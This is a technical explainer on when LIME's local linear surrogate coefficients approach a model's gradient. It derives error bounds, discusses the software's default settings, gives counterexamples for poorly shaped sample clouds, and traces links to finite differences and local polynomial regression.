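# When LIME explanations approach a model's gradient, and when they do not

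## What do LIME and gradient attribution each compute?

LIME and gradient attribution both explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it matters to that prediction. Gradient attribution gets its numbers by differentiating the model. LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") feeds the model many altered copies of the input and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The two sets of numbers agree under some conditions but measure quite different things under others.

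### The model, the anchor point and the gradient

The model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, the features, and returns one number. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, that number is the prediction. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of one class, and each class gets its own explanation. The anchor point $x_0$ is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain.

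The partial derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $j$, written $\partial_j f(x_0)$, is the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. The gradient $\nabla f(x_0)$ is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives.

For example, the two-feature model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^3+3x_1x_2$ outputs 7 at the anchor point $(1,2)$. Its partial derivatives are $3x_1^2+3x_2$ and $3x_1$, so its gradient at the anchor point is $(9,3)$. As a check, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.01 raises the output by 0.0903, about 9 times 0.01.

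The gradient depends on the point where it is evaluated. At $(0,2)$ the same model has gradient $(6,0)$, so the second feature seems not to matter. Each partial derivative also has units of output per unit of feature. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres shrinks its partial derivative by a factor of 100, though the model behaves as before.

### Gradient attribution and two ways of averaging it

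The simplest form of gradient attribution uses $\nabla f(x_0)$ as the explanation. Baehrens and colleagues proposed it in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). For a classifier with two classes, their "explanation vector" is the gradient of the positive class's probability at the anchor point, and entries far from zero mark the features that influence the decision. In their general version for several classes, a positive entry means that increasing the feature *lowers* the probability of the predicted class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied gradients to image-classifying neural networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). The derivatives for each pixel form a saliency map, which highlights the areas that discriminate in favour of a given class.

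Saliency maps tend to look noisy, plausibly because the derivative of $f$ can fluctuate sharply over very small distances, which makes its value at one point less meaningful than its average nearby. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) repeat this explanation in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the opposite problem, in which a feature with a strong overall effect has a tiny derivative at the anchor point because the output has already levelled off there.

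*SmoothGrad* (2017), by Smilkov and colleagues, introduced the method of that name as a remedy. It adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient there, and averages over many such draws:

$$\mathrm{SG}_\sigma(x_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x_0+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, independent for each feature, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sampling width. In practice, SmoothGrad averages over a finite number of noisy copies of the input. In the two-feature example, the first entry, $3x_1^2+3x_2$, averages to $9+3\sigma^2$, and the second stays at 3. So SmoothGrad gives $(9.75,3)$ for $\sigma=0.5$ and $(12,3)$ for $\sigma=1$.

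In practice, SmoothGrad for images differs slightly from the formula. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes averaging *normalised* saliency maps and keeping each noisy image within the valid range of pixel values. The connection with LIME concerns the average of the raw, signed gradients, which is how Agarwal and colleagues define SmoothGrad.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, average along a line instead of over a cloud. The user picks a baseline $b$, a reference input such as an all-black image, and computes

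$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x_0)=(x_{0,j}-b_j)\int_0^1 \partial_j f\big(b+t(x_0-b)\big)\,dt.$$

The integral is the average derivative along the straight path from baseline to anchor point, and the factor in front is the change in feature $j$ along that path. With baseline $(0,0)$, the example gives $(4,3)$. These entries add up to 7, which is $f(x_0)-f(b)$, as they always do for a smooth model. They are therefore in units of output, whereas gradient entries are in units of output per unit of feature. Even for a linear model, integrated gradients and the gradient give different numbers.

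### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted to explain *any* classifier, so they treated $f$ as a black box that accepts inputs and returns outputs. They also wanted explanations that people could read, which in their view ruled out gradients over thousands of features and long linear formulas.

LIME starts with interpretable features, which may differ from the features the model uses. For example, a text classifier may work on word embeddings (lists of numbers that encode words), while the explanation uses only whether each word is present. We write $z$ for the interpretable description of an input.

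Next comes sampling. LIME generates $n$ perturbed inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each with its description $z_i$, and queries the model at every one of them to get $f(x_i)$. Each sample also gets a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the anchor point. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi_i=\exp(-D(x_0,x_i)^2/\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the kernel bandwidth: a sample at distance $\nu$ gets weight 0.37, and one at distance $2\nu$ gets 0.02. (They write $\sigma$ for this quantity, which invites confusion with the sampling width. The sampling width controls where the samples fall. The bandwidth controls how much each counts once it is there.)

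The last step fits a linear formula, the surrogate, to the recorded outputs by least squares. For any candidate formula, take the gap between its value and the model's output at each sample, square the gap, and add up the squares; the best formula is the one with the smallest total. LIME multiplies each square by the sample's weight, so that misses near the anchor point cost more, and adds a penalty on large coefficients:

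$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2 .$$

The coefficients $\beta_j$ are the explanation, and $\beta_0$ is an intercept that users mostly ignore. The penalty shown is the ridge penalty, which the LIME software uses. The method in the 2016 paper instead allowed at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. It selected $K$ features with the Lasso, which penalizes the coefficients' absolute size and drives many of them to exactly zero, and then fitted the selected features' coefficients by least squares without a penalty.

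We can compute a LIME fit by hand for the two-feature model, using $x_1$ and $x_2$ themselves as the interpretable features, weighting all samples equally and dropping the penalty. At $(1.1,2)$, $(0.9,2)$, $(1,2.1)$ and $(1,1.9)$, the model outputs 7.931, 6.129, 7.3 and 6.7, and the least-squares coefficients are 9.01 and 3. By Taylor's theorem, sampling this close to the anchor point nearly recovers the gradient there, $(9,3)$, without differentiating the model. If we move the four points out to a distance of 1 from the anchor point, the coefficients become 10 and 3, and the first is no longer close to the corresponding partial derivative.

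The surrogate may not be faithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the anchor point, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the samples and showing the estimate to the user. The software returns the weighted $R^2$ with every explanation, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than a constant. This measures local fidelity only on the samples LIME drew, with the weights it used.

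### Three procedures under one name

The description above does not specify what the interpretable features are, and the meaning of the coefficients depends on that choice. Three quite different procedures are called LIME.

For *continuous features*, the surrogate uses the model's own numerical features, as in the example with four queries. The simplest version is continuous LIME, or C-LIME, which Agarwal and colleagues defined for their theoretical work. It draws samples from a Gaussian centred on the anchor point and fits a linear model with no penalty. It also has no kernel weights, because Gaussian samples already cluster near the anchor point. Its coefficients are slopes, in the same units as a gradient, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that this version exactly matches SmoothGrad.

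By default, the LIME software divides each feature in a table of numbers into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. Suppose the quartiles for age are 30, 41 and 55, and the anchor point is a customer aged 34. The interpretable feature is then "age between 30 and 41", with value 1 or 0. To make a sample, LIME draws a bin for each feature, draws a value inside that bin from a truncated Gaussian, and passes the values to the model. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each value landed in the same bin as the anchor point. The surrogate's coefficient for age compares customers inside the bin with those outside it, both younger and older, so it is not a slope. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), who gave the first theoretical analysis of this procedure in *Explaining the Explainer*, write that with binning "we lose the obvious link with the gradient".

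*On/off features for images and text.* For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), and each interpretable feature records whether a patch is intact or painted over. For text, each feature records whether a word is present or deleted. The anchor point is the list of all ones, and every sample switches some parts off. A coefficient here estimates how much removing a whole part lowers the output, whereas a derivative describes the effect of very small changes. In an example from the LIME repository, a classifier gives a post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Subtracting both coefficients gives about 0.31, which is close to the classifier's actual output when both words are deleted.

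### What the software does by default

Most people who say they "ran LIME" used the Python package with its default settings, so those settings matter as much as the paper. The table draws on the package's documentation and source code. As of May 2025, the Ecosyste.ms directory record *Lime* showed no change to the repository since July 2024.

| | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | same quartile bin as the anchor point | patch intact | word present |
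| How samples arise | a bin for each feature, at its training-data frequency | each patch off with probability ½ | a random number of words deleted |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine, times 100 |
| Kernel bandwidth | 0.75√d | 0.25 | 25 |
| Ridge penalty λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features reported | at most 10 | all patches, in effect | at most 10 |

The LIME package computes its weights as $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$. The 2016 paper's formula lacks the 2, so a bandwidth of 1 in the package corresponds to 1.41 in the paper. Garreau and von Luxburg include the 2 in their kernel, but they report the default bandwidth for tables as $0.75d$, while the code uses $0.75\sqrt d$. With 16 features, these formulas give 12 and 3 respectively. The default bandwidth for text is 100 times the one for images, but the two are equivalent because the text module also multiplies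 its distances by 100. When an image patch is "off", the package fills it with the patch's average colour unless the user chooses another, whereas the 2016 paper used grey.

These bandwidths are wide, so LIME is less local than its name suggests. In the binned version, the distance between a sample and the anchor point is the square root of the number of features whose bins differ. However many features there are, a sample that differs in all of them still gets weight $\exp(-1/1.125)\approx0.41$, compared with 1 for the anchor point. An image with half its patches painted over gets a weight of about 0.50.

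With binning off, the LIME package draws samples from a Gaussian centred on the mean of the training data. Setting `sample_around_instance` moves the centre to the anchor point. In the copy of the tabular code at Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, this option has no effect when binning is on, which is the default.

Making the package behave like continuous LIME therefore requires changing two settings, and some differences remain even then. The noise added to each feature has a standard deviation equal to that feature's standard deviation in the training set, and the package has no parameter for reducing it. The package also keeps its kernel weights and ridge penalty unless the user replaces them. It standardises the features before the fit, so each coefficient is the change in output per standard deviation of the feature. Dividing a coefficient by that standard deviation makes it comparable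 to a partial derivative. Without this division, two explanations that agree can appear to rank the features differently.

### Why a link between the two would be useful

Computing a gradient normally takes backpropagation, which works backwards through a neural network's layers to obtain derivatives and so requires access to the network's internals. LIME requires only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, which is all that a customer of a proprietary model usually has. If LIME's coefficients approximate the gradient, the customer can learn the model's local sensitivities without access to its internals.

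The substitution could also run the other way, to save time. Ribeiro and colleagues report under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, but around 10 minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network. A gradient costs roughly one pass forwards through the network and one pass back. (The random forest shows the limits of the swap: its output moves in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and explains nothing.)

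Researchers were differentiating stand-ins for models before LIME. For classifiers that return only a label, without a probability, Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient of a Parzen window estimator, a smooth estimate built from nearby data points. Someone who wants only the gradient of a smooth model can also estimate it from queries without LIME. Changing each feature slightly in turn and dividing the change in output by the size of the step takes $d+1$ queries and no regression.

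The link between LIME and the gradient matters mainly because many LIME explanations already exist, and a reader who sees a coefficient of 0.3 beside a feature will naturally assume that increasing the feature increases the output. Whether that is true depends on the features, sampling, weights and penalty used to compute the coefficient. A proven link also lets researchers apply results about one method to the other. Agarwal and colleagues first showed that SmoothGrad explanations of nearby inputs cannot differ much, then used the equivalence to extend that guarantee to continuous LIME without a separate proof.

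## Why does a linear fit close to a point recover the gradient?

A smooth function is almost straight close to any point, and a least-squares line through almost straight data has almost the right slope. LIME's coefficients should therefore approach the gradient as the samples get closer to the anchor point. But a slope is a change in output divided by a change in input, and both are tiny near the anchor point. Even a small departure from straightness could therefore distort the ratio, depending on how the samples spread out.

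### The slope is the gradient plus a curvature term

Write a perturbed input as $x_0+Z$, where the perturbation $Z$ is a random vector with one entry per feature. Take the simplest fit, in the model's own features, with no kernel weights and no penalty. It chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_0+Z)-\beta_0-\beta\cdot Z)^2\big].$$

The algebra is the same whether $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole sampling distribution or over the $n$ samples that LIME drew.

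Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta_0$ to zero gives $\beta_0=\mathbb{E}[f(x_0+Z)]-\beta\cdot\mathbb{E}[Z]$. Doing the same for $\beta$, and substituting this intercept, gives

$$\beta=C^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Z,f(x_0+Z)\big).$$

$C$ is the covariance matrix of $Z$, with the variances of the feature perturbations on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,f)$ is the vector of covariances between each feature's perturbation and the output. With one feature, the formula reduces to the usual regression slope, covariance divided by variance. Agarwal and colleagues derive the formula for Gaussian samples, but the calculation does not require them to be Gaussian.

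Now expand the model around the anchor point:

$$f(x_0+Z)=f(x_0)+\nabla f(x_0)\cdot Z+r(Z).$$

The remainder $r(Z)$ is whatever the straight-line approximation misses. Put this into the slope formula, one term at a time. The constant $f(x_0)$ has zero covariance with anything, so it drops out. The linear term contributes $C^{-1}C\,\nabla f(x_0)$, which is just the gradient. That leaves

$$\beta=\nabla f(x_0)+C^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,r).$$

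This equation is exact at any distance from the anchor point. If the model is linear, $r$ is zero and the fit returns the gradient no matter how widely the samples are spread. Otherwise, the second term is the entire gap between the fit and the gradient.

### How large the error can be

Suppose the second derivative of $f$ along any straight line is at most $L$ in absolute value in a region containing the samples and the line segments joining them to the anchor point. Then Taylor's theorem gives $|r(Z)|\le \tfrac{L}{2}\|Z\|^2$, where $\|Z\|$ is the sample's distance from the anchor point.

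To bound the error term, rescale the samples. The vector $C^{-1/2}Z$ has variance 1 in every direction. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the covariance of $r$ with any one direction of the rescaled samples is at most the standard deviation of $r$. That in turn is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^4}$. Undoing the rescaling multiplies lengths by at most $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(C)}$, where $\lambda_{\min}(C)$, the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, is the variance of the samples in the direction in which they spread least. The result is

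$$\|\beta-\nabla f(x_0)\|\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^4}}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(C)}}.$$

The numerator measures how far out the samples go, and the denominator measures the width of the sample cloud in its narrowest direction. If the cloud shrinks by a factor of 10 and keeps its shape, the numerator falls by a factor of 100 and the denominator by a factor of 10, so the bound falls by a factor of 10.

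For Gaussian samples with width $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features, $\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^4=\sigma^4d(d+2)$ and $\lambda_{\min}(C)=\sigma^2$, so the bound is $\tfrac{L}{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d(d+2)}$. It grows with $d$ because Gaussian samples tend to lie farther from the centre in higher dimensions. With 100 features, a typical sample is about $10\sigma$ away.

This bound is loose when there are many features. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) studies $\mathbb{E}[f(x_0+\sigma u)\,u]/\sigma$ for standard Gaussian $u$, which is the slope formula above with $C=\sigma^2I$. When the function values are exact, the paper bounds the distance between this expectation and the gradient by $L\sigma\sqrt d$. The paper's bound equals the earlier one at $d=2$ and is smaller for $d\geq 3$. With 16 features, it is $4L\sigma$,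 while the earlier bound is about $8.5L\sigma$.

How small does $\sigma$ have to be in practice? Take a logistic classifier, which applies an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the features, with 16 standardised features and a weight vector of length 3. The steepest curvature of the S-curve is about 0.096, so $L\approx0.096\times9\approx0.87$. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the tighter bound asks for $\sigma$ below about 0.003 standard deviations. At the LIME package's fixed width of one standard deviation, the bound is about 3.5. No gradient of this model is longer than 0.75, so at that width the bound guarantees nothing. (The fit may still be decent. Bounds of this kind describe the worst function with the given $L$.)

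### Why samples on both sides help

Bounds that use only $L$ miss a cancellation. Split the remainder into its quadratic part and the rest:

$$r(Z)=\tfrac12 Z^{\top}HZ+r_3(Z),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the anchor point. Suppose $Z$ and $-Z$ are equally likely. The quadratic part takes the same value at both, while $Z$ itself changes sign, so their product averages to zero. Curvature bends the function equally on both sides and leaves the fitted slope alone. Only $r_3$ contributes to the error.

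If $H$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then $|r_3(Z)|\le\tfrac{M}{6}\|Z\|^3$, and the same argument as before gives

$$\|\beta-\nabla f(x_0)\|\;\le\;\frac{M}{6}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^6}}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(C)}}.$$

The error is now second-order in the cloud's width instead of first-order, so shrinking the cloud by a factor of 10 shrinks the bound by a factor of 100. For Gaussian samples, the bound is $\tfrac{M}{6}\sigma^2\sqrt{d(d+2)(d+4)}$. Berahas and colleagues give $dM\sigma^2$ for the same quantity, a bound that is smaller only when there are 30 or more features.

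The second-order bound is much tighter than the first-order bound for the four-point fit to $x_1^3+3x_1x_2$ at $(1,2)$, which used mirrored pairs of points 0.1 from the center. In that region $L$ is about 7.8, so the first-order bound on the error is 0.55. With $M=6$, the second-order bound is 0.014. The actual error is 0.01.

One-sided sampling loses the cancellation. Take $f(x)=x^3$ at $x_0=1$, where the gradient is 3. In terms of the perturbation, $f(1+Z)=1+3Z+3Z^2+Z^3$. If $Z$ is uniform on $[-h,h]$, the $Z^2$ term drops out by symmetry, and the slope is

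$$3+\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^4]}{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}=3+\frac{h^4/5}{h^2/3}=3+0.6h^2.$$

If $Z$ is uniform on $[0,h]$, its variance is $h^2/12$, its covariance with $Z^2$ is $h^3/12$, and its covariance with $Z^3$ is $3h^4/40$. The slope becomes $3+3h+0.9h^2$.

| $h$ | Samples on $[1-h,1+h]$ | Samples on $[1,1+h]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.006 | 3.309 |
| 0.01 | 3.00006 | 3.03009 |

Both columns tend to 3, but the right-hand one converges more slowly because the one-sided fit estimates the gradient slightly away from 1. The interval $[1,1+h]$ is symmetric about its midpoint, $1+h/2$, so the fit is a good estimate of the gradient there, which is $3(1+h/2)^2=3+3h+0.75h^2$. The remaining $0.15h^2$ in the fitted slope is the symmetric formula's error for an interval of half the width.

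### What the result needs

The bounds used second derivatives, but the error can go to zero without them. Suppose $Z=hU$, where $U$ has a fixed distribution and $h$ shrinks. Then the error is $C_U^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(U,\,r(hU)/h)$, where $C_U$ is the covariance matrix of $U$. Differentiability at $x_0$ means exactly that $r(hU)/h$ goes to zero, and the covariance then goes to zero too, as long as $f$ doesn't grow too fast and the tails of $U$ aren't too heavy.

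Diekema and Koornwinder (2011) give a full proof for one feature in *Differentiation by integration using orthogonal polynomials, a survey*. The proof covers any sampling distribution of fixed shape with finite moments, including one-sided distributions. It requires only that $f$ be continuous, have a derivative at the point, and grow no faster than a polynomial if samples can fall arbitrarily far away.

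Convergence can be slow, though, if the function has no second derivative at the point. For example, $|x|^{1.5}$ has derivative 0 at the origin but infinite curvature there. A linear fit to uniform samples on $[0,h]$ has a slope of about $1.03\sqrt h$, so reducing the error by a factor of 10 requires reducing $h$ by a factor of 100.

If $f$ has no derivative at $x_0$, there is no gradient for the fitted slope to converge to. The slope may still have a limit as the sampling region shrinks, but that limit can depend on how the samples are chosen. For $|x|$ at 0, uniform samples on $[-h,h]$ give slope 0 at every $h$, while samples on $[0,h]$ give 1 and samples on $[-h,0]$ give $-1$.

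The derivation also assumed that the surrogate's inputs are the amounts added to the original features. If someone instead perturbs a feature by a percentage, feeding the model $x_0e^{z}$ and fitting a line in $z$, the slope tends to $x_0f'(x_0)$. For $x^3$ at 2 that is 24, though the derivative is 12. The slope is now the derivative of the output with respect to $z$, and the reader has to divide it by $x_0$ to get $f'(x_0)$. No such conversion exists for binary inputs, because they cannot change by a tiny amount.

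The fit also needs an intercept. If a line fitted to $x^2$ near 1 is forced through the origin, it must also pass close to $(1,1)$, so its slope tends to 1, although the gradient is 2. With several features and equal, independent Gaussian noise in each, the fit without an intercept gets the gradient right in every direction except along $x_0$. In that direction it must reproduce the value $f(x_0)$ rather than the rate of change. For the two-feature example at $(1,2)$, the coefficients tend to $(7.4,-0.2)$ instead of $(9,3)$, so even the sign of the second is wrong. One can safely leave out the intercept after measuring every feature from $x_0$ and subtracting $f(x_0)$ from every output.

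Finally, the samples must spread in every direction, or $C$ has no inverse. *Error bounds for overdetermined and underdetermined generalized centred simplex gradients* (Hare, Jarry–Bolduc and Planiden, 2020) gives an example with three features. The function is $ax_1+(a+1)x_2+(4-a)x_3$, where $a$ is any number, and the samples are the origin, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. The outputs are 0, 4 and 5 for every $a$. The gradient could therefore be $(0,1,4)$ or $(4,5,0)$, for example, and no fitting method can determine the gradient from these samples.

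The samples determine only the part of the gradient that lies in their own plane. Here that part is $(1,2,3)$ for every $a$, and it equals the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data. The same problem arises in LIME whenever there are fewer samples than features. A thousand perturbed copies of a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values cannot determine the full gradient over those values, however close the copies are to the original.

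### Closeness alone is not enough

Samples can spread in every direction and still spread too little in one of them for the slopes to approach the gradient. A simpler condition given in *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) is therefore false as stated. The paper claims that, for its variant of LIME without a sparsity constraint, the slopes tend to the gradient for any family of continuous sampling distributions whose mass concentrates on the anchor point.

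A linear fit can miss the gradient when the samples lie on a curve. Let the model be $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2$, which ignores its second feature, and let the anchor point be the origin, where the gradient is $(0,0)$. Take the three samples $(0,0)$, $(h,h^2)$ and $(-h,h^2)$. All three lie on the parabola $x_2=x_1^2$, so the linear formula "output equals $x_2$" matches the model at each one. The fit therefore returns $(0,1)$ with a perfect $R^2$ no matter how small $h$ is, giving full credit to a feature the model does not use.

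Three points are not a continuous distribution, but blurring the parabola a little makes one. Let $U$ and $W$ be independent standard normal variables, and set

$$Z_1=hU,\qquad Z_2=h^2(U^2-1)+h^2W.$$

Both have mean zero, and both shrink to zero with $h$. The term with $W$ thickens the curve into a genuine two-dimensional cloud. The variances are $h^2$ and $3h^4$, and the covariance between the two is zero, because $U(U^2-1)$ averages to zero. The output is $h^2U^2$. Its covariance with $Z_1$ is zero, and its covariance with $Z_2$ is $2h^4$. The slopes are therefore

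$$\beta=\Big(0,\;\frac{2h^4}{3h^4}\Big)=\Big(0,\tfrac23\Big)$$

for every $h$. Moving closer does not help at all.

The samples reach a distance of order $h$ in the first direction but only of order $h^2$ in the second. With $L=2$, the error bound therefore tends to 1 instead of 0 as $h$ shrinks, so it does not guarantee that the fit recovers the gradient. The error is larger if the samples spread even less in the second direction. With $h^3$ in place of $h^2$ in the formula for $Z_2$, the second slope becomes $2/(3h)$, which is about 67 at $h=0.01$ and grows without limit as $h$ shrinks.

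This failure requires at least two features, provided the samples stay inside a shrinking interval. Diekema and Koornwinder report Cioranescu's 1938 result that, for one feature and a function with a continuous derivative, the fitted slope always equals the true derivative at some point in the interval containing the samples. As the interval shrinks to $x_0$, the slope therefore converges to the derivative at $x_0$.

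Even with one feature, a few distant samples can keep the slope from approaching the gradient. In the $x^3$ example at 1, suppose $Z=hU$ with probability $1-h^2$, and $Z$ is otherwise 1 or $-1$ with equal chance. As $h$ shrinks, almost all of the samples concentrate near the anchor point, but the distant ones contribute half of the variance in the limit, and the slope tends to 3.5 instead of 3.

For models with bounded second derivatives, the bound gives a correct version of the statement, which requires $\mathbb{E}\|Z\|^4/\lambda_{\min}(C)$ to go to zero. Any cloud of samples that shrinks without changing shape meets this condition. Gaudel and colleagues use a Gaussian with equal widths for tables and a uniform distribution on a shrinking cube for images. Both meet the condition, so the mistake does not affect their method. A shrinking Gaussian would work with any covariance, because its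 fitted slope is an average of nearby gradients. The cube lies entirely on one side of the anchor point, so the error in the image version shrinks more slowly, at first order.

Standard LIME perturbs each feature separately, so its samples do not lie along a curve, but a sampler designed to produce only realistic inputs can draw samples that do. If a table lists both a quantity and its square, realistic samples always lie on a parabola. A model that uses only the first column, as $x_1^2$, has gradient $(2,0)$ at the point $(1,1)$, but a linear fit on such samples gives coefficients $(0,1)$. The fitted formula predicts the model's outputs perfectly on realistic inputs, but it fails when one column changes and the other stays fixed, which is the kind of change a partial derivative measures.

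### The same result in three older fields

Estimating a derivative by fitting a line is much older than LIME, and several groups found it independently. Diekema and Koornwinder trace the one-feature version from Cioranescu through Haslam-Jones in 1953 and Lanczos in 1956 to Savitzky and Golay, who were working on spectroscopy, in 1964. None of the later three cited the earlier work. Lanczos's formula is

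$$\frac{3}{2h^3}\int_{-h}^{h}f(x_0+t)\,t\,dt,$$

which is the covariance of $t$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $t$, for $t$ uniform on $[-h,h]$. *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)* (2026) credits Burch and colleagues with the observation that this is the slope of the least-squares line.

*Finite differences* fit a linear surrogate with the fewest possible queries, one at $x_0$ and one after a step of size $\sigma$ along each feature. A linear surrogate in $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, the slopes and the intercept, so it matches all $d+1$ queries exactly. Its slopes are the forward differences $\big(f(x_0+\sigma e_j)-f(x_0)\big)/\sigma$, where $e_j$ is a unit step in feature $j$. Berahas and colleagues bound their total error by $\tfrac12\sqrt d\,L\sigma$. Stepping in both directions roughly doubles the number of queries and gives central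 differences, with the bound $\tfrac16\sqrt d\,M\sigma^2$. As before, the bound goes from first order to second order in $\sigma$.

Researchers in *derivative-free optimisation*, who minimise functions they can evaluate but not differentiate, generalised this to steps in arbitrary directions. They want to reuse old function values, so they cannot require steps along the axes, and the shape of the sample set became a central concern. For $d$ steps of length at most $\sigma$, Berahas and colleagues obtain the forward-difference bound multiplied by $\|Q^{-1}\|$, where the rows of the matrix $Q$ are the steps divided by $\sigma$. This factor is 1 when the steps are perpendicular and of full length, and it grows without bound as they approach linear dependence. It plays the same role as $\lambda_{\min}(C)$ does for a random cloud.

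Another measure of shape in this field is Λ-poisedness. For each sample, take the linear function that equals 1 at that sample and 0 at all the others. Λ bounds how large any of these functions gets in the region of interest. *Geometry of Sample Sets in Derivative Free Optimization. Part II* (2005) ext​ends earlier work on such geometry by Conn, Scheinberg and Vicente from exact interpolation to regression, where there are more samples than unknowns, as in LIME.

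*On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (2025) bounds the gradient error of an exactly fitted linear model by $\tfrac12dL\Lambda$ times the radius of the region. The three points on the parabola have a radius of about $h$ but rise only $h^2$ in the second direction, so Λ grows like $1/h$. Λ times the radius therefore stays constant, and the bound does not shrink as $h$ does. Optimisers still rely on Λ-poisedness, which *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees* (2026) uses to guarantee accurate linear models.

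This literature also explains why LIME fits a regression when a simpler average would have the same limit. With Gaussian samples, one could instead average $\big(f(x_0+\sigma u)-f(x_0)\big)u/\sigma$ over the draws. This divides by the known variance $\sigma^2$, whereas least squares divides by the covariance of the samples drawn. For a linear model with 16 features, least squares recovers the gradient exactly from 17 queries. The average is still off by about 6% of the gradient's length after 5,000 queries, according to the variance formula that Berahas and colleagues use. They conclude that such averages offer no advantage over finite differences or interpolation in standard optimisation.

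*Local linear regression* in statistics is the same weighted least-squares fit as LIME's, without the penalty, and statisticians read off its slope as an estimate of the derivative. Chang and Braun (2026), in *Bias Reduction for Local Polynomial Derivative Estimation*, write out the average slope for a symmetric kernel with bandwidth $h$:

$$f'(x_0)+\frac{\mu_4}{6\mu_2}\,h^2f'''(x_0)+\dots,$$

where $\mu_2$ and $\mu_4$ are the kernel's average squared and fourth-power distances at $h=1$. A uniform kernel has $\mu_2=\tfrac13$ and $\mu_4=\tfrac15$, and $x^3$ has third derivative 6, which gives back the $0.6h^2$ in the worked example. A Gaussian kernel gives $3h^2$.

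Because the leading error is proportional to $h^2$, one can remove it by fitting at several bandwidths, plotting the fitted slope against $h^2$, and extending the line back to $h^2=0$. Chang and Braun describe this correction, which they adapt from earlier work on estimating the function itself, and it applies directly to LIME-style fits. In the running example, the four-point fits at distances 0.1 and 1 gave 9.01 and 10 for the first slope. Extending the line through these two values to $h^2=0$ gives 9, the exact partial derivative.

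### How close is too close?

Statisticians cannot make the bandwidth arbitrarily small, because their data are noisy. Chang and Braun give the variance of the estimated slope as proportional to $1/(nh^3)$. One factor of $1/h$ arises because only about $nh$ of the $n$ observations fall inside the window. The other two come from dividing noisy outputs by small steps. LIME generates its own samples, so it avoids the shortage of nearby points. It also avoids the noise if the model always returns exactly the same output for the same input.

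For such a model, random sampling causes a milder error. A finite batch of Gaussian samples is never perfectly symmetric, so the quadratic part of the remainder does not cancel completely. The remaining error is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so it shrinks as the samples move closer to the point. For $x^3$ at 1, the fitted slope scatters around $3+3\sigma^2$ with a standard deviation of about $9.5\sigma/\sqrt n$. With 5,000 samples and $\sigma=0.1$, the systematic error $3\sigma^2$ is 0.03 and the scatter is 0.013. At $\sigma=0.01$, they are 0.0003 and 0.0013.

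This explains a puzzle in the paper by Agarwal and colleagues. In their theorem on continuous LIME, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Yet in their experiment with a small neural network that predicts bankruptcies, continuous LIME and SmoothGrad converged faster at smaller $\sigma$. They suspect that the mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis.

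A more specific cause is that the proof starts from the formula for a fit without an intercept and centres neither the features nor the outputs. In that formula the constant $f(x_0)$ does not cancel, and dividing its sampling noise by small steps produces an error that grows like $1/\sigma$. The missing intercept also explains why the bound includes the length of the anchor point's feature vector. With an intercept, that length cannot matter, because moving the origin of the feature space leaves the slopes unchanged. Berahas and colleagues get the same growing error when they average $f(x_0+\sigma u)\,u/\sigma$, and they remove it by subtracting $f(x_0)$ from each output.

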